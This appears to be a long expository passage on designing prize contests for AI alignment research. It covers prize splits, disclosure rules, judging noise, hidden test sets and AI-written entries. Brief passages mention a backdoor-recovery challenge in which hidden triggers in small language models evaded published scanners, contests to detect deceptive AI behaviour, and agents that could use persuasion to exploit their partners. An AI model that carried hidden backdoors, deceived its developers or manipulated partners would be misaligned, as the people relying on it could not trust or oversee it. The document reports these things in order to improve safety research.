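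Theory therefore gives no general answer. *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) reports a randomised trial run with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher, a life sciences company. Participants had 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories access medical equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 worked alone and the rest formed 39 teams.

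The researchers randomly assigned these entrants to two groups. In one group, the best entry won $15,000. In the other, the top ten entries split the same total, with $6,000 for first place, $3,000 for second, $1,500 for third, $900 for fourth and $600 for each of the next six. Six industry experts judged the entries on novelty and four other qualities.

| Result | Single prize | Ten prizes | Could the difference easily be chance? |
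|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants who submitted a project | 33% | 30% | Yes |
| Average overall rank (higher is better) | 2.7 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Average novelty rank (higher is better) | 3.2 | 2.6 | No (*p* = 0.042) |

The single prize produced more novel work but did not clearly change overall quality or the number of entries. This fits the idea that people take more risks when second place wins nothing. Teams were about 50% more likely to submit a project under the single prize, while individuals were not.

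Teams' entries ranked 24% higher for novelty under the single prize. Individuals' entries gained less, and their gain could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two gains could also easily have been due to chance, so the trial, which had only 42 submissions to compare, does not show that the novelty effect is specific to teams.

The trial also cannot show how the division of the money affects who enters, because participants learned about it only after they had signed up. In a survey before the winners were announced, most people in both groups, including the eventual winner of the $15,000, said they preferred several prizes. A sponsor that offers a single prize might therefore get bolder entries from fewer people.

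For alignment, whether to offer one prize or several depends on what the sponsor expects to receive. A single prize suits a target that one team could plausibly reach, while several smaller prizes suit a problem where partial ideas are useful, as in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest. A sponsor can also divide a prize to encourage entrants to disclose their work early.

### What a billion-dollar alignment prize might buy

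In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered whether to help set up a heavily advertised prize for solving important problems in alignment. The author, a self-described junior generalist, spent about 16 hours on the work and warned that it probably contained mistakes, but it is still useful because it states its assumptions.

One estimate, made with 70% confidence, was that the project would cost between $10 million and $2 billion. The low end was based on a failed pilot with a $1 million prize and $10 million in running costs. The high end allowed for a $1 billion prize that might be worth repeating.

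To estimate how much research such a prize would produce, the author used the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The calculation had four steps:

1. People had spent about 1 million hours on one of the problems, known as P versus NP, according to an estimate by Superlinear, a prize platform.
2. If the other six had attracted as much work, the total was 7 million hours over roughly 20 years.
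3. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one-fortieth of that, or 175,000 hours.
4. A $1 billion prize would therefore cost about $5,700 for each hour of research.

The author estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to then, so the prize would have added about 5%.

The answer depends heavily on the one-fortieth in step 3, which was a guess. The author gave the prize a 5% chance of doing as well as a quarter of the Millennium total. The last row of this table adds a less successful case for comparison.

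| Share of the Millennium total | Research hours | Cost per hour of a $1 billion prize | Cost per hour of a $100 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 |
| One-fortieth | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| One four-hundredth | 17,500 | $57,000 | $5,700 |

The $100 million column is based on the assumption that the smaller prize would attract as much work as the $1 billion prize. The author thought this was fairly plausible for the middle row and said the prize should probably be $10 million to $100 million instead of $1 billion. If the smaller prize attracted only 80% as much work, the middle figure would rise from $570 to about $710 an hour.

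The comparison with the Millennium problems is even less secure. Steps 1 and 2 extend a rough estimate for one very famous problem to six others. They also include all the work on these problems, when they should include only the extra work that people did because of the prize. Taken literally, the calculation implies that the Clay Institute attracted 7 million hours of work by offering $7 million, or $1 an hour. Many mathematicians would have worked on these problems without the money.

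The author later doubted this comparison too. Oliver Zhang, who had experience with earlier AI safety prizes, pointed out that the Millennium problems carry great prestige among mathematicians, which a new alignment prize would lack. The author accepted that this made the project look somewhat less promising and suggested starting instead from the results of existing alignment and machine-learning prizes. The published figures do not include this correction. The author also warned that the funding situation had changed significantly since the work was done.

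The value of the hours is also uncertain. The author assumed they would be about as useful as earlier alignment research, because a large prize might attract brilliant people from other fields. A colleague, Marie Buhl, replied that most participants would have to be new to alignment, or the prize would merely redirect existing work. She also doubted that the people most motivated by money would be the best researchers.

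Cost per hour is an incomplete test of a first-past-the-post prize, because the sponsor keeps the money if nobody wins. With a 2% chance of paying out $1 billion, the expected payment would be $20 million, or about $114 for each of the 175,000 hours. The author thought that failing to pay out could still harm the reputation of alignment research. If somebody did solve a problem worth $1 billion, the number of hours it took would hardly matter.

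The estimate is also very pessimistic compared with the contest model. In that model, if many entrants believed that one of them was certain to win $1 billion, they should together spend almost that much. At $100 an hour, 175,000 hours are worth only $17.5 million, less than 2% of the prize. Total spending would be this low if entrants thought the sponsor would probably never have to pay, or if few suitable people were interested in the money. A larger prize would do little to solve either problem.

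The case for a billion-dollar prize is therefore weak, at least until someone finds a problem clearly worth that much. The author saw the lack of such a problem as the main obstacle, and reported another person's view that several $10 million contests for different kinds of researcher might work better than one $100 million contest. There is also some evidence that medals can be more effective than cash.

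### Entrants who cannot pay for the work

Even a generous prize will not attract people who cannot afford to try. In the earlier example, an attempt costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of winning $500,000. The team breaks even on average, but it loses $100,000 four times out of five. A company could treat this as one of many projects, while a student or a small laboratory might be unable to raise the money. A lender or investor would have to judge whether the idea was any good, the difficulty the prize was meant to avoid.

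A sponsor can deal with this by combining a grant with a smaller prize. If it pays $60,000 of the team's costs, the team has to find only $40,000, so a $200,000 prize is enough for it to break even. The average cost to the sponsor does not change:

| Arrangement | Grant | Prize | Team's loss if it fails | Sponsor's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize only | None | $500,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
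| Grant and prize | $60,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |

The sponsor takes on more of the risk and must also choose whom to fund. Giving $60,000 to everyone who asked would attract teams with little chance of success, so the sponsor could instead hold an open first round and offer grants only to the finalists. Choosing finalists would bring back some of the guesswork of awarding grants, but the sponsor would have first-round entries to judge.

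A team given an unconditional $60,000 cash grant could keep the money and do nothing, which would be more profitable than spending $100,000 for a one-in-five chance of winning $200,000. The sponsor can avoid this by paying in stages as the team does the work, or by providing something useful only for the project, such as computing time or access to a model.

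## Contests that reward sharing and cooperation

A prize that pays only the winner gives entrants a reason to keep their work secret. A team that publishes a half-finished method helps its rivals finish it, and one that reports a failure saves them from repeating it. Teams that drop out have little reason to write up what went wrong.

Competing teams can waste a lot of work when they don't share results. Suppose ten teams face 20 plausible approaches, only one of which works, and testing an approach takes a month. If the teams divided the list and reported their results, they would test all 20 in two months, whereas if each team chose at random and shared nothing, they would test only about 13 on average.

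In safety research, unreported failures can also affect people outside the contest. If a team finds that a method for monitoring AI systems doesn't work and doesn't tell anyone, a developer may keep relying on the method. Sponsors of safety prizes therefore usually want failures made public.

### Announcing successes or hiding them

However, sponsors sometimes do better by not telling entrants everything. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies contests in which nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The sponsor benefits only from the first success, and decides how to divide a fixed prize and what to tell entrants about one another's results.

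A sponsor can announce the first success immediately and give that entrant the whole prize. This makes the reward for winning as large as possible and keeps others from working on a problem that someone has already solved. But if the sponsor has promised to announce any success and has announced none, each entrant knows that all the others have failed too. Entrants may then conclude that the problem has no solution and stop too early.

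Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, turned a simple version of the model into a laboratory game for two players. Each player can draw a chip from a bag of 20, up to twice, and a green chip wins a $40 prize. The bag has an 80% chance of containing some green chips; otherwise, all the chips are black. Players receive $6 for each draw they decline, so drawing has a cost.

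In one version, a bag with any green chips has 15 of them, so each draw from it has a 75% chance of success. A player who draws a black chip should lower their estimate of the chance that the bag contains green chips from 80% to 50%. If their rival has also drawn a black chip, the chance falls to 20%. The table shows the average winnings from a second draw after a failed first one, assuming that a rival who has failed also draws again.

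| Rules | Average winnings from a second draw | Is it worth giving up $6? |
|---|---|---|
| Results public, first success takes all | $3.75 if the rival failed, nothing if the rival succeeded | No |
| Results public, successful players share | $3.75 if the rival failed, $15 if the rival succeeded | Only if the rival succeeded |
| Results hidden, first success takes all | $2.34 | No |
| Results hidden, successful players share | $7.97 | Yes |

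Under the last set of rules, a player who has failed does not know whether the rival succeeded. There is a 37.5% chance that the rival did, in which case the bag must contain green chips and a second draw has a 75% chance of winning half the prize, for an expected value of $15. There is a 62.5% chance that the rival also failed, in which case a second draw is worth only $3.75. On average the draw is worth $7.97, so the player tries again.

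The sponsor has to change both rules, hiding results and sharing the prize. If it hides results but still pays only the first success, a player gains nothing from a second draw when the rival has already won. If it shares the prize but announces results, it encourages a second draw only when somebody has already succeeded. Changing both raises the chance of at least one success from 75% to about 80% and adds 0.8 draws on average.

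In the full model, the best design depends on whether an entrant would carry on after learning that others had succeeded. Suppose the prize is $1 million and a team has roughly a 10% chance each month of solving the problem, if it has a solution. A month's work is then worth about $100,000 if the team would keep the whole prize, $50,000 if it would share the prize with one other team, and $33,000 if it would share with two.

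- If a month's work costs $60,000, sharing with even one rival is not worthwhile. The sponsor should announce the first success and pay one winner.
- If it costs $30,000 and there are two or three teams, the sponsor should hide all results until the deadline and divide the prize equally among the successful teams.
- If it costs $30,000 and there are ten teams, the sponsor should say nothing until three have succeeded and then announce it.

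Let *w* be the prize, λ the rate of success per period on a solvable problem, *c* the cost of working for one period and *N* the number of entrants. For contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one, Halac and colleagues proved that hiding everything is best if λ*w*/*N* > *c*, and that announcing the first success is best if λ*w*/2 < *c*.

Hidden sharing is less useful if entrants already know that a solution exists, or if one team's failure is not evidence about another's chances. Alignment teams often try very different methods, so the second condition may partly apply to them. The model also leaves out one of the main benefits of publishing a failure, which is that other teams learn what not to try. The model therefore supports caution about announcing that nobody has succeeded, but it does not support hiding what entrants have learned. A hidden contest must also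 run until its deadline, which is a serious drawback if developers need the solution sooner.

Deck and Kimbrough tried the game on 56 people, mostly undergraduates. In the version with 15 green chips, players who had failed were about 60 percentage points more likely to draw again when results were hidden and the prize was shared than when results were public and the first success took the whole prize. With five green chips, theory predicted the opposite, but the researchers found no clear difference. Players also drew again more often than theory predicted when results were hidden and the first success took the whole prize.

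The experiment supports the idea that news of other people's failures discourages further attempts. However, all participants saw the four sets of rules in the same order, though they could go back and change their answers. Drawing a chip is also very different from deciding whether to spend another six months on research.

### Sharing code during a contest

A sponsor can also make entrants' methods public while the contest is running. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this with 733 members of TopCoder, the programming contest company. Entrants had to write a program to identify the gene segments that made up a genetic sequence, a task that came from Harvard Medical School. Software scored each submission for accuracy and speed, and entrants could keep improving their programs for two weeks.

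The researchers randomly divided entrants into three groups with similar levels of skill. In the closed group, entrants could see each other's scores but not code. In the open group, everyone could read each submission as soon as it arrived. A mixed group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second.

Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, all of the money went to the five best entries. In the open group, half went to the five best entries and half to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

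| Result | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Total submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group, and they did less work. Those who answered a survey reported an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. But they made heavy use of one another's code. Of the 33 who submitted something, 30 looked at other entrants' solutions, an average of 34 each. The open group found a much better program than the closed group did, with less than a third as many submissions.

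The open group also tried fewer approaches, which the researchers defined as different combinations of ten basic techniques. Entrants could see which approaches scored well and concentrated on those. This worked for the genetics problem, but it could fail badly if an early leader used an approach that could not be improved much. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's better score may not carry over to other problems, and they put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse.

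There was also only one group for each set of rules, so one excellent early submission could have raised the scores of everyone in the open group who copied it. The prizes for the best entries were half as large in that group, so people may have done less work because of the money rather than the openness. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, makes this criticism and adds that entrants in the closed group had no real way to earn credit for helping others.

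The same benefit would be harder to get in alignment contests. Entrants could see immediately from the automatic score which code was worth copying. Without a reliable score, they might copy whatever looked most impressive. The mixed group's results suggest a compromise in which teams work separately at first, so that they try a range of approaches, and then publish what they have. That group had the highest median score, and its best score fell between those of the other two groups.

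### Interim prizes and mergers

A sponsor can pay teams to publish their methods before a contest ends. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program did. It also offered a $50,000 progress prize each year until someone reached the target. The leading team had to publish a description of its method to collect the progress prize.

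The Netflix Prize lasted almost three years, and its progress prizes let other teams build on the leader's work. They also rewarded improvements that fell short of the contest's 10% target. BellKor, a team of AT&T researchers, won the first progress prize in 2007 with an improvement of 8.43%.

Netflix also allowed teams to merge, and mergers decided the contest. BellKor joined a team called BigChaos to win the 2008 progress prize with a 9.44% improvement. In 2009 the two joined a third team, Pragmatic Theory, and passed 10%. This started a final 30-day period, in which many of their rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble. The two coalitions tied on the hidden test set, and BellKor's won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

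Merging was useful because the errors of programs that make different mistakes can offset each other. If two programs are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their predictions reduces the typical error by about 29%. The gains in the Netflix contest were much smaller because the programs tended to make mistakes on the same films.

A merger makes financial sense for two teams if it raises their combined chance of winning. If each has a 30% chance of winning $1 million, each can expect $300,000 on average. If merging gives them a 70% chance and they split the prize equally, each can expect $350,000. But merged teams share their methods only with each other, and the contest has one fewer independent team. The teams also need work that they can combine. Mergers could suit a safety contest to detect deceptive behaviour, where several detectors together may catch more than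 a single detector would, but they would help less in a contest that needed a single new idea.

### ARC Prize 2026

ARC Prize 2026 combines interim prizes, shared tools and open-source conditions. It offers $2 million in three tracks and rewards general problem-solving by AI, not safety. ARC Prize is also the name of the organisation that runs the contest, and one of its stated goals is to "accelerate the discovery of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

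One track uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions. An AI agent has to explore each game and work out both the rules and the goal. The organisers keep some games hidden so that entrants cannot prepare for them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* divides the track's $850,000 as follows:

| Prize | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | $700,000 | The first eligible agent to score 100% |
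| Top scores | $75,000 | The five best agents, with $40,000 for first place |
| Two milestone prizes | $37,500 each | The three best agents at each interim deadline whose makers publish their code |

If nobody wins the grand prize, it carries over to the next annual contest. ARC Prize expects leading entrants to make their work open source in any case, so the milestone prizes mainly affect when they publish.

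A leading team can earn $25,000 by publishing at a milestone, but a rival may then improve on its code and beat it. If the team is competing only for the $40,000 first prize, publishing is more profitable than secrecy unless it lowers the team's chance of winning by more than 62.5 percentage points. If the team thinks it could soon win the $700,000 grand prize, a fall of more than about 3.6 points would make secrecy more profitable. A team close to a complete solution is therefore the least likely to publish for a milestone prize.

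The first milestone closed on 30 June with three winners (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs won first place with "The Duck", which plays each game by writing and running short programs. The other two winners, "Reki" and "forge", take images of the game as input and choose the next action from a list. Both used the organisers' template but replaced its language model with Gemma-4-31B.

The template reduced these teams' work, but it may also have led them to similar designs. This resembles the convergence in Boudreau and Lakhani's open group, although three winners are too few to establish a pattern.

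The winners also published some useful negative results. Tufa Labs reported that its hand-built tools made its agent worse. The best run of "forge" had all its extra features turned off, and its author warned that scores on the public games did not reliably predict contest scores. Other entrants could use these findings well before the final deadline of 2 November. A safety prize could encourage similar reports by requiring entrants to list their failed attempts before they receive interim payments.

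### Contests in which AI agents must cooperate

In some contests, entrants compete to build AI agents that have to work with other agents. These contests do not necessarily encourage the entrants themselves to share anything.

In Microsoft's Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge (2017), two players had to work together to catch a pig in a version of the video game Minecraft. Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche's *Presenting the winners of the Project Malmo Collaborative AI Challenge* compares the task to the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but each can catch something smaller alone. If a share of the stag is worth 25 points and the smaller catch is worth 5, a hunter should go for the stag only if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other will too.

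An agent in the challenge was not told what kind of partner it had, so it had to judge from the partner's behaviour whether to cooperate. More than 80 teams of postgraduate students from 26 countries entered. Microsoft judged them on how high and consistent their agents' scores were, and how novel and creative their methods were. Winners received places at a summer school or computing grants worth up to $20,000.

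Kuno and Schwiderski-Grosche, who both worked for Microsoft, call the challenge an unqualified success. They also report that many different methods achieved very similar scores. This might mean that there are several good ways to build a cooperative agent, or that the game was too simple to show which methods were better.

The Melting Pot contest (2023) tested whether agents could cooperate with strangers in a wider range of situations. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, ran it with partners including Google DeepMind. In one of the games, players earned points by eating apples, but the apples stopped growing if nobody cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning earned no points, so each player scored highest when somebody else did it.

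Entrants trained their agents, and the organisers then placed these agents in groups with others they had never met. An entrant's score was the average number of points their own agents earned. More than 600 people took part, and several entries beat the organisers' standard agents. But an agent could score well by eating apples while strangers cleaned the river. The organisers could expose this by filling most of a group with one entrant's agents, which would leave few strangers to do the cleaning.

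The Concordia contest (2024) applied the same idea to agents built on language models. The agents took part in text-based stories, where they might haggle over a price, agree on which pub to visit or decide whether to join a strike. Again, the organisers tested them with unfamiliar partners and in new situations. The organisers found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a social norm. A more persuasive agent would probably score better, but it could also use that skill to take advantage of its partners.

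## How entries are judged

When a contest closes, software can apply the win condition to every entry if the result is a number, such as the share of test problems a program solves. For an essay or a research proposal, the sponsor needs a panel of experts, who will often disagree.

### An entry's route through a panel contest

Organisers first check whether an entry is eligible. Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder, set fairly typical rules for its AI Worldviews Contest. Essays had to be original, in English and first published between 23 September 2022 and 31 May 2023. Authors had to be adults. The rules excluded the funder's employees and their immediate families, as well as residents and nationals of Quebec, Puerto Rico and anywhere else that bans such contests.

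Next, a screening panel read the essays without knowing who wrote them and removed any that were not written in good faith. Judges then shortlisted at least 24 finalists and chose six winners from them.

Hiding entrants' names stops judges from favouring friends or famous researchers, but this is hard to do in a small field. Open Philanthropy encouraged entrants to post their essays on two public forums, where a judge could have seen who wrote them. It kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs.

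Judges should score entries separately before they discuss them, because the first opinion voiced tends to influence the others. The organiser then has to correct for harsh and lenient judges. In 2022 a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest for "distillations", or clear explanations of existing AI safety research. It received 48 entries, and two of the five judges, who all worked on alignment, read each one. They scored qualities such as depth of understanding and clarity, gave an overall rating out of ten, and could add unlimited points for an "X-factor" that the other criteria missed.

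The organiser combined the marks in four steps:

1. Divide each score by that judge's average. If a judge's average was 40, a score of 50 became 1.25.
2. Keep the entries that both judges had scored above their own averages. There were 19.
3. Put all the adjusted scores for these entries in one list, highest first, so that each entry appeared twice.
4. Add each entry's two places in the list. The lowest totals won.

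Because the first step divides each mark by the judge's average, a 50 from a harsh judge can beat a 66 from a lenient one. If the lenient judge's average is 60, the 66 becomes only 1.10. But this does not correct for how widely a judge's marks vary. Suppose two judges both average 40, but one gives marks from 35 to 45 and the other from 10 to 70. The second judge's favourite scores 1.75 and the first judge's only 1.13. A common remedy is to subtract the judge's average from each mark and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out that judge's marks are. Neither method can distinguish a lenient judge from one who happened to get better entries, and each judge in this contest read only about 19.

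Adding places also favours an entry that both judges liked over one that only one judge thought outstanding. An entry placed 1st and 25th totals 26 and loses to one placed 12th and 13th, which totals 25. That is reasonable for a contest in clear writing but could be a mistake in a search for a rare breakthrough.

The organiser looked again at entries on which the judges had disagreed. One entry qualified for an award because one judge had rated it so highly, although the other had rated it slightly below average. The organiser later found an error in the record of the judges' scores, and the entry received $500. A second person could catch such errors by checking the records before the sponsor announces the winners.

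### How much judging errors matter

Suppose a contest has 100 entries whose quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best entry is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

A single judge gives each entry a score equal to its quality plus a random error. Quality and error each have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top score is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 above the mean. Only half the variation in scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality is on average only half that far above the mean, or about 1.8.

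Averaging the scores of *k* independent judges divides the variance of the error by *k*. The winner's average quality is then 2.5/√(1 + 1/*k*):

| Judges for each entry | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 2.4 |
| No judging errors | 2.5 |

This assumes that errors are also normally distributed, equally large for good and bad entries, and unrelated from one judge to the next. The last assumption is doubtful in alignment, where many judges know the same arguments and may share the same blind spots. If half of the error variance is common to all the judges, the winner reaches only about 2.0 with four judges, and adding more judges hardly helps. A sponsor would then gain more from choosing judges who think differently from one another.

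If four judges each read all 100 entries, they do 400 readings. If one judge reads everything and the other three read only that judge's top 20, the total falls to 160, but there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the first judge leaves out the best entry. With a shortlist of ten, the chance is about one in four.

### Judges who reward what changes their minds

Open Philanthropy wanted essays that would improve its own thinking, so the judges gave 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and 33% to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. Entrants could write about either the probability that somebody would develop AGI by 2043 or, assuming AGI arrived by 2070, the probability that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe.

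Under this rule, an essay's chances depend on what the judges thought before they read it. The panel's estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. A good argument that the probability is 40% might greatly change the mind of a judge who started at 5% but have little effect on one who started at 50%. A sound essay that confirmed the judges' views could do well only by clarifying the issues or making the judges more certain. The rule also doesn't guard against arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

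*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 entries. The six winners shared $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. One of the top two essays argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. The other argued that evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI capability that would make existing alignment methods fail. Another winning essay estimated a chance of under 1% that AI systems would become deceptive by default.

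Readers noticed that the winners were mostly sceptical of AI risk. Some took this as a sign that the funder was becoming less worried, and one was upset that it would do so when the problem seemed more urgent than ever. The organiser replied that the essays, taken together, had not changed the judges' views very much. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the funder, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to the funder's views.

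The reply explains the choice of winners, but not how essays that barely changed the judges' minds scored well on the main criterion. The judges may have chosen the essays that moved them most, even if none moved them far. They may also have rewarded good arguments regardless of the conclusion, since Schukraft wrote that they sometimes liked a crisp case for a conclusion they rejected. The announcement gave no estimates from before and after the judging. A future sponsor could ask each judge to write down a probability before and after reading each finalist, and publish the average change.

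Schukraft also said that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, as one would expect from the noise calculation. This is a good reason not to treat the list of winners as a summary of the evidence.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A sponsor can rely less on opinion if it measures what it can and leaves only the rest to a panel. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 did this. The organisers asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of what usually happens. In one winning task, the model had to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ended in "heavy", but larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder".

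In the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), each entrant submitted at least 300 questions with answers and explained why the task mattered. The organisers tested the questions on models of many sizes, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind. An entrant who picked questions that happened to confuse one public series of models would probably fail on the private ones. Crowd workers checked the answers, because anyone can make large models appear to do worse by swapping correct and incorrect answers.

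A panel of reviewers then scored each task from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including the clarity of the trend, the harm that failure could cause and how surprising the result was. The organisers used these reviews to decide the awards. Their criteria for a grand prize were much stricter than those for accepting a task:

| Criterion | Accepted task | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Performance falls fairly steadily as models grow | Performance falls at every step |
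| Generality | Some public and some private models do worse | Every model series tested does worse |
| Importance | A fairly convincing case that failure would harm someone or shows where models fail | A very convincing case with major implications for research or use |
| Reproducibility | A weaker trend when someone rebuilds the task from its description | A similar or stronger trend |

The organisers received 99 entries over two rounds. They awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but none of the five second prizes of $20,000 and no grand prize of $100,000. They paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Many tasks showed the trend, but the organisers thought that none demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough to win a larger prize.

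The checks missed an apparent flaw in one winning logic task. A reader commenting on the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, noticed that the task's correct answer always seemed to be "yes". A model that tended to answer "no" would fail such a task however well it reasoned. Crowd workers had agreed with 98.8% of the task's answers, but checking answers one at a time would not reveal this pattern.

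Larger models soon reversed many of the trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of the 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, only rose on one, and still fell on four. An early version of the paper had changed some tasks, such as by giving the models a worked example, and was revised after an objection from the contest's side.

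On many of the six tasks that showed a reversal, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues add that GPT-4 did well on several of the winning tasks but poorly on the one about altered quotations.

Some critics had expected the trends to reverse because they thought the early winning entries showed a lack of ability in the models rather than misalignment, and the results partly support them. Withholding the larger prizes also looks wise in retrospect, although the organisers did so because they doubted the entries' importance, not because they predicted the reversals. If they had paid on the measured trend alone, they would have spent much more on effects that were already disappearing.

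### Public leaderboards and hidden tests

Automatic scoring removes disagreement between judges, but entrants can fit their work to the test. Suppose a leaderboard uses 400 questions and a system can answer half of all such questions. Luck will typically move its score by about 2.5 percentage points. If the entrant submits 100 equally good versions, and luck affects each one separately, the best will score about 56% on the leaderboard but only about 50% on new questions.

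Sponsors therefore keep a hidden test set, which is a group of problems that entrants never see. Zindi's *Evaluation Complete* (2026) gives the results of a contest in which entrants adapted language models to diagnose faults in telephone networks. The organisers reran the leading entries on the public test and then tried them on private data:

| Model size | Entry | Public score | Private score |
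|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Winner | 0.908 | 47.6% |
| 32 billion parameters | Runner-up | 0.891 | 31.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | Winner | 0.905 | 53.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | Runner-up | 0.924 | 43.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Winner | 0.792 | 20.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Runner-up | 0.896 | 12.0% |

The private questions may have been harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop in scores. But in two of the three groups, the runner-up had a higher public score than the winner and a lower private score. Without the private data, the prizes in those groups could have gone to entries that worked less well on new problems.

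Several of the top-ranked entrants failed to supply their model, code and report, and some scores could not be reproduced. Another entrant complained that the winner in the smallest group had used a conventional machine-learning program to find the faults and the language model only to explain them. The rules should have excluded this more clearly. The organiser replied that he had expected entrants to use the language model for the whole diagnosis, but that the rival entries had either failed to reproduce their scores or done badly on new data.

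Contests can give some awards for scores on a hidden test set and others for papers. In 2025 the best entry in ARC Prize's main contest scored 24.0% on the private test and won $25,000, while the grand prize went unclaimed. The best paper won $50,000, so entrants could earn more for a useful idea than for the highest score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) sets a target of 85% on the same test, but because this is the test's last year in the contest, the top score will win the grand prize whether or not it reaches the target.

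### Tests collected after the deadline

Even a hidden test is unreliable if its problems come from material that AI systems have already seen. Konwinski (2024), in *Konwinski Prize*, gives this as his reason for collecting the K Prize's problems after the deadline. He based the contest on SWE-bench, an existing test in which AI systems try to fix real faults in public software. SWE-bench's problems and the code they come from are public, so a system may have seen the answers in training.

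Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner of the K Prize's first round solved only 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. The contest was aimed at smaller, open models, so the low score may not be due only to the loss of memorised answers, and the results are not directly comparable with those of the best systems on SWE-bench. The results also don't show what AI systems can do in 2026.

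If a sponsor collects the test problems after entries close, entrants must wait for their results, and the problems may be harder in one round than in the next. The sponsor also needs a steady supply of new problems with known answers. Software projects produce these all the time, but nobody has a similar supply of confirmed cases in which an AI system deceived its developers.

Fresh problems can still have faulty tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the K Prize had faulty tests at the same rate, a perfect programmer could score as little as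 84% and miss the 90% needed for the $1 million. A sponsor that relies on automatic scoring should therefore let entrants appeal to a person.

### Answers sealed in advance

Entrants also have to trust that the sponsor will not change the answer once entries arrive, unless the sponsor uses a cryptographic commitment. Before the contest, the sponsor combines the answer with a random string, puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can practically work out the answer from the code, but when the sponsor reveals the answer and the string, anyone can repeat the calculation. If the sponsor has changed even one letter, the new code will not match the published one.

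Chia, a cryptocurrency company, used a similar method in a contest to speed up a calculation (Chia 2019). Entrants knew only a hash of the inputs the judges would use. All four entries were much faster than the company's own program, but two had problems with certain inputs. The company advised entrants to test their programs on as many random inputs as possible.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes an AI safety contest in which entrants had to find a hidden trigger in one of seven small language models. The organisers committed to the answer before launch. By their own account, published scanning tools all missed the backdoor.

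If a sponsor leaves out the random string, entrants can hash their own guesses and see whether the codes match. Jane Street could have given its entrants this automatic check, but it would have accepted only the exact trigger, and the warm-up model also responded to other mentions of pi. A commitment proves that the sponsor has not changed the official answer, but that answer may still be incomplete or wrong.

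### Entries written by AI

AI systems can now win some contests. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people in a four-hour programming contest. Taking part cost the company about $1,300.

Organisers have responded to AI entries in different ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes a separate exhibition match between an OpenAI system and the human finalists. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best person. Because the match was separate, people could still win the main event. Chalk (2026), in *AI kills another coding competition*, reports that the Atari Homebrew Awards, for amateur games, instead closed after eight years, and quotes a refusal to give awards to the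 output of language models.

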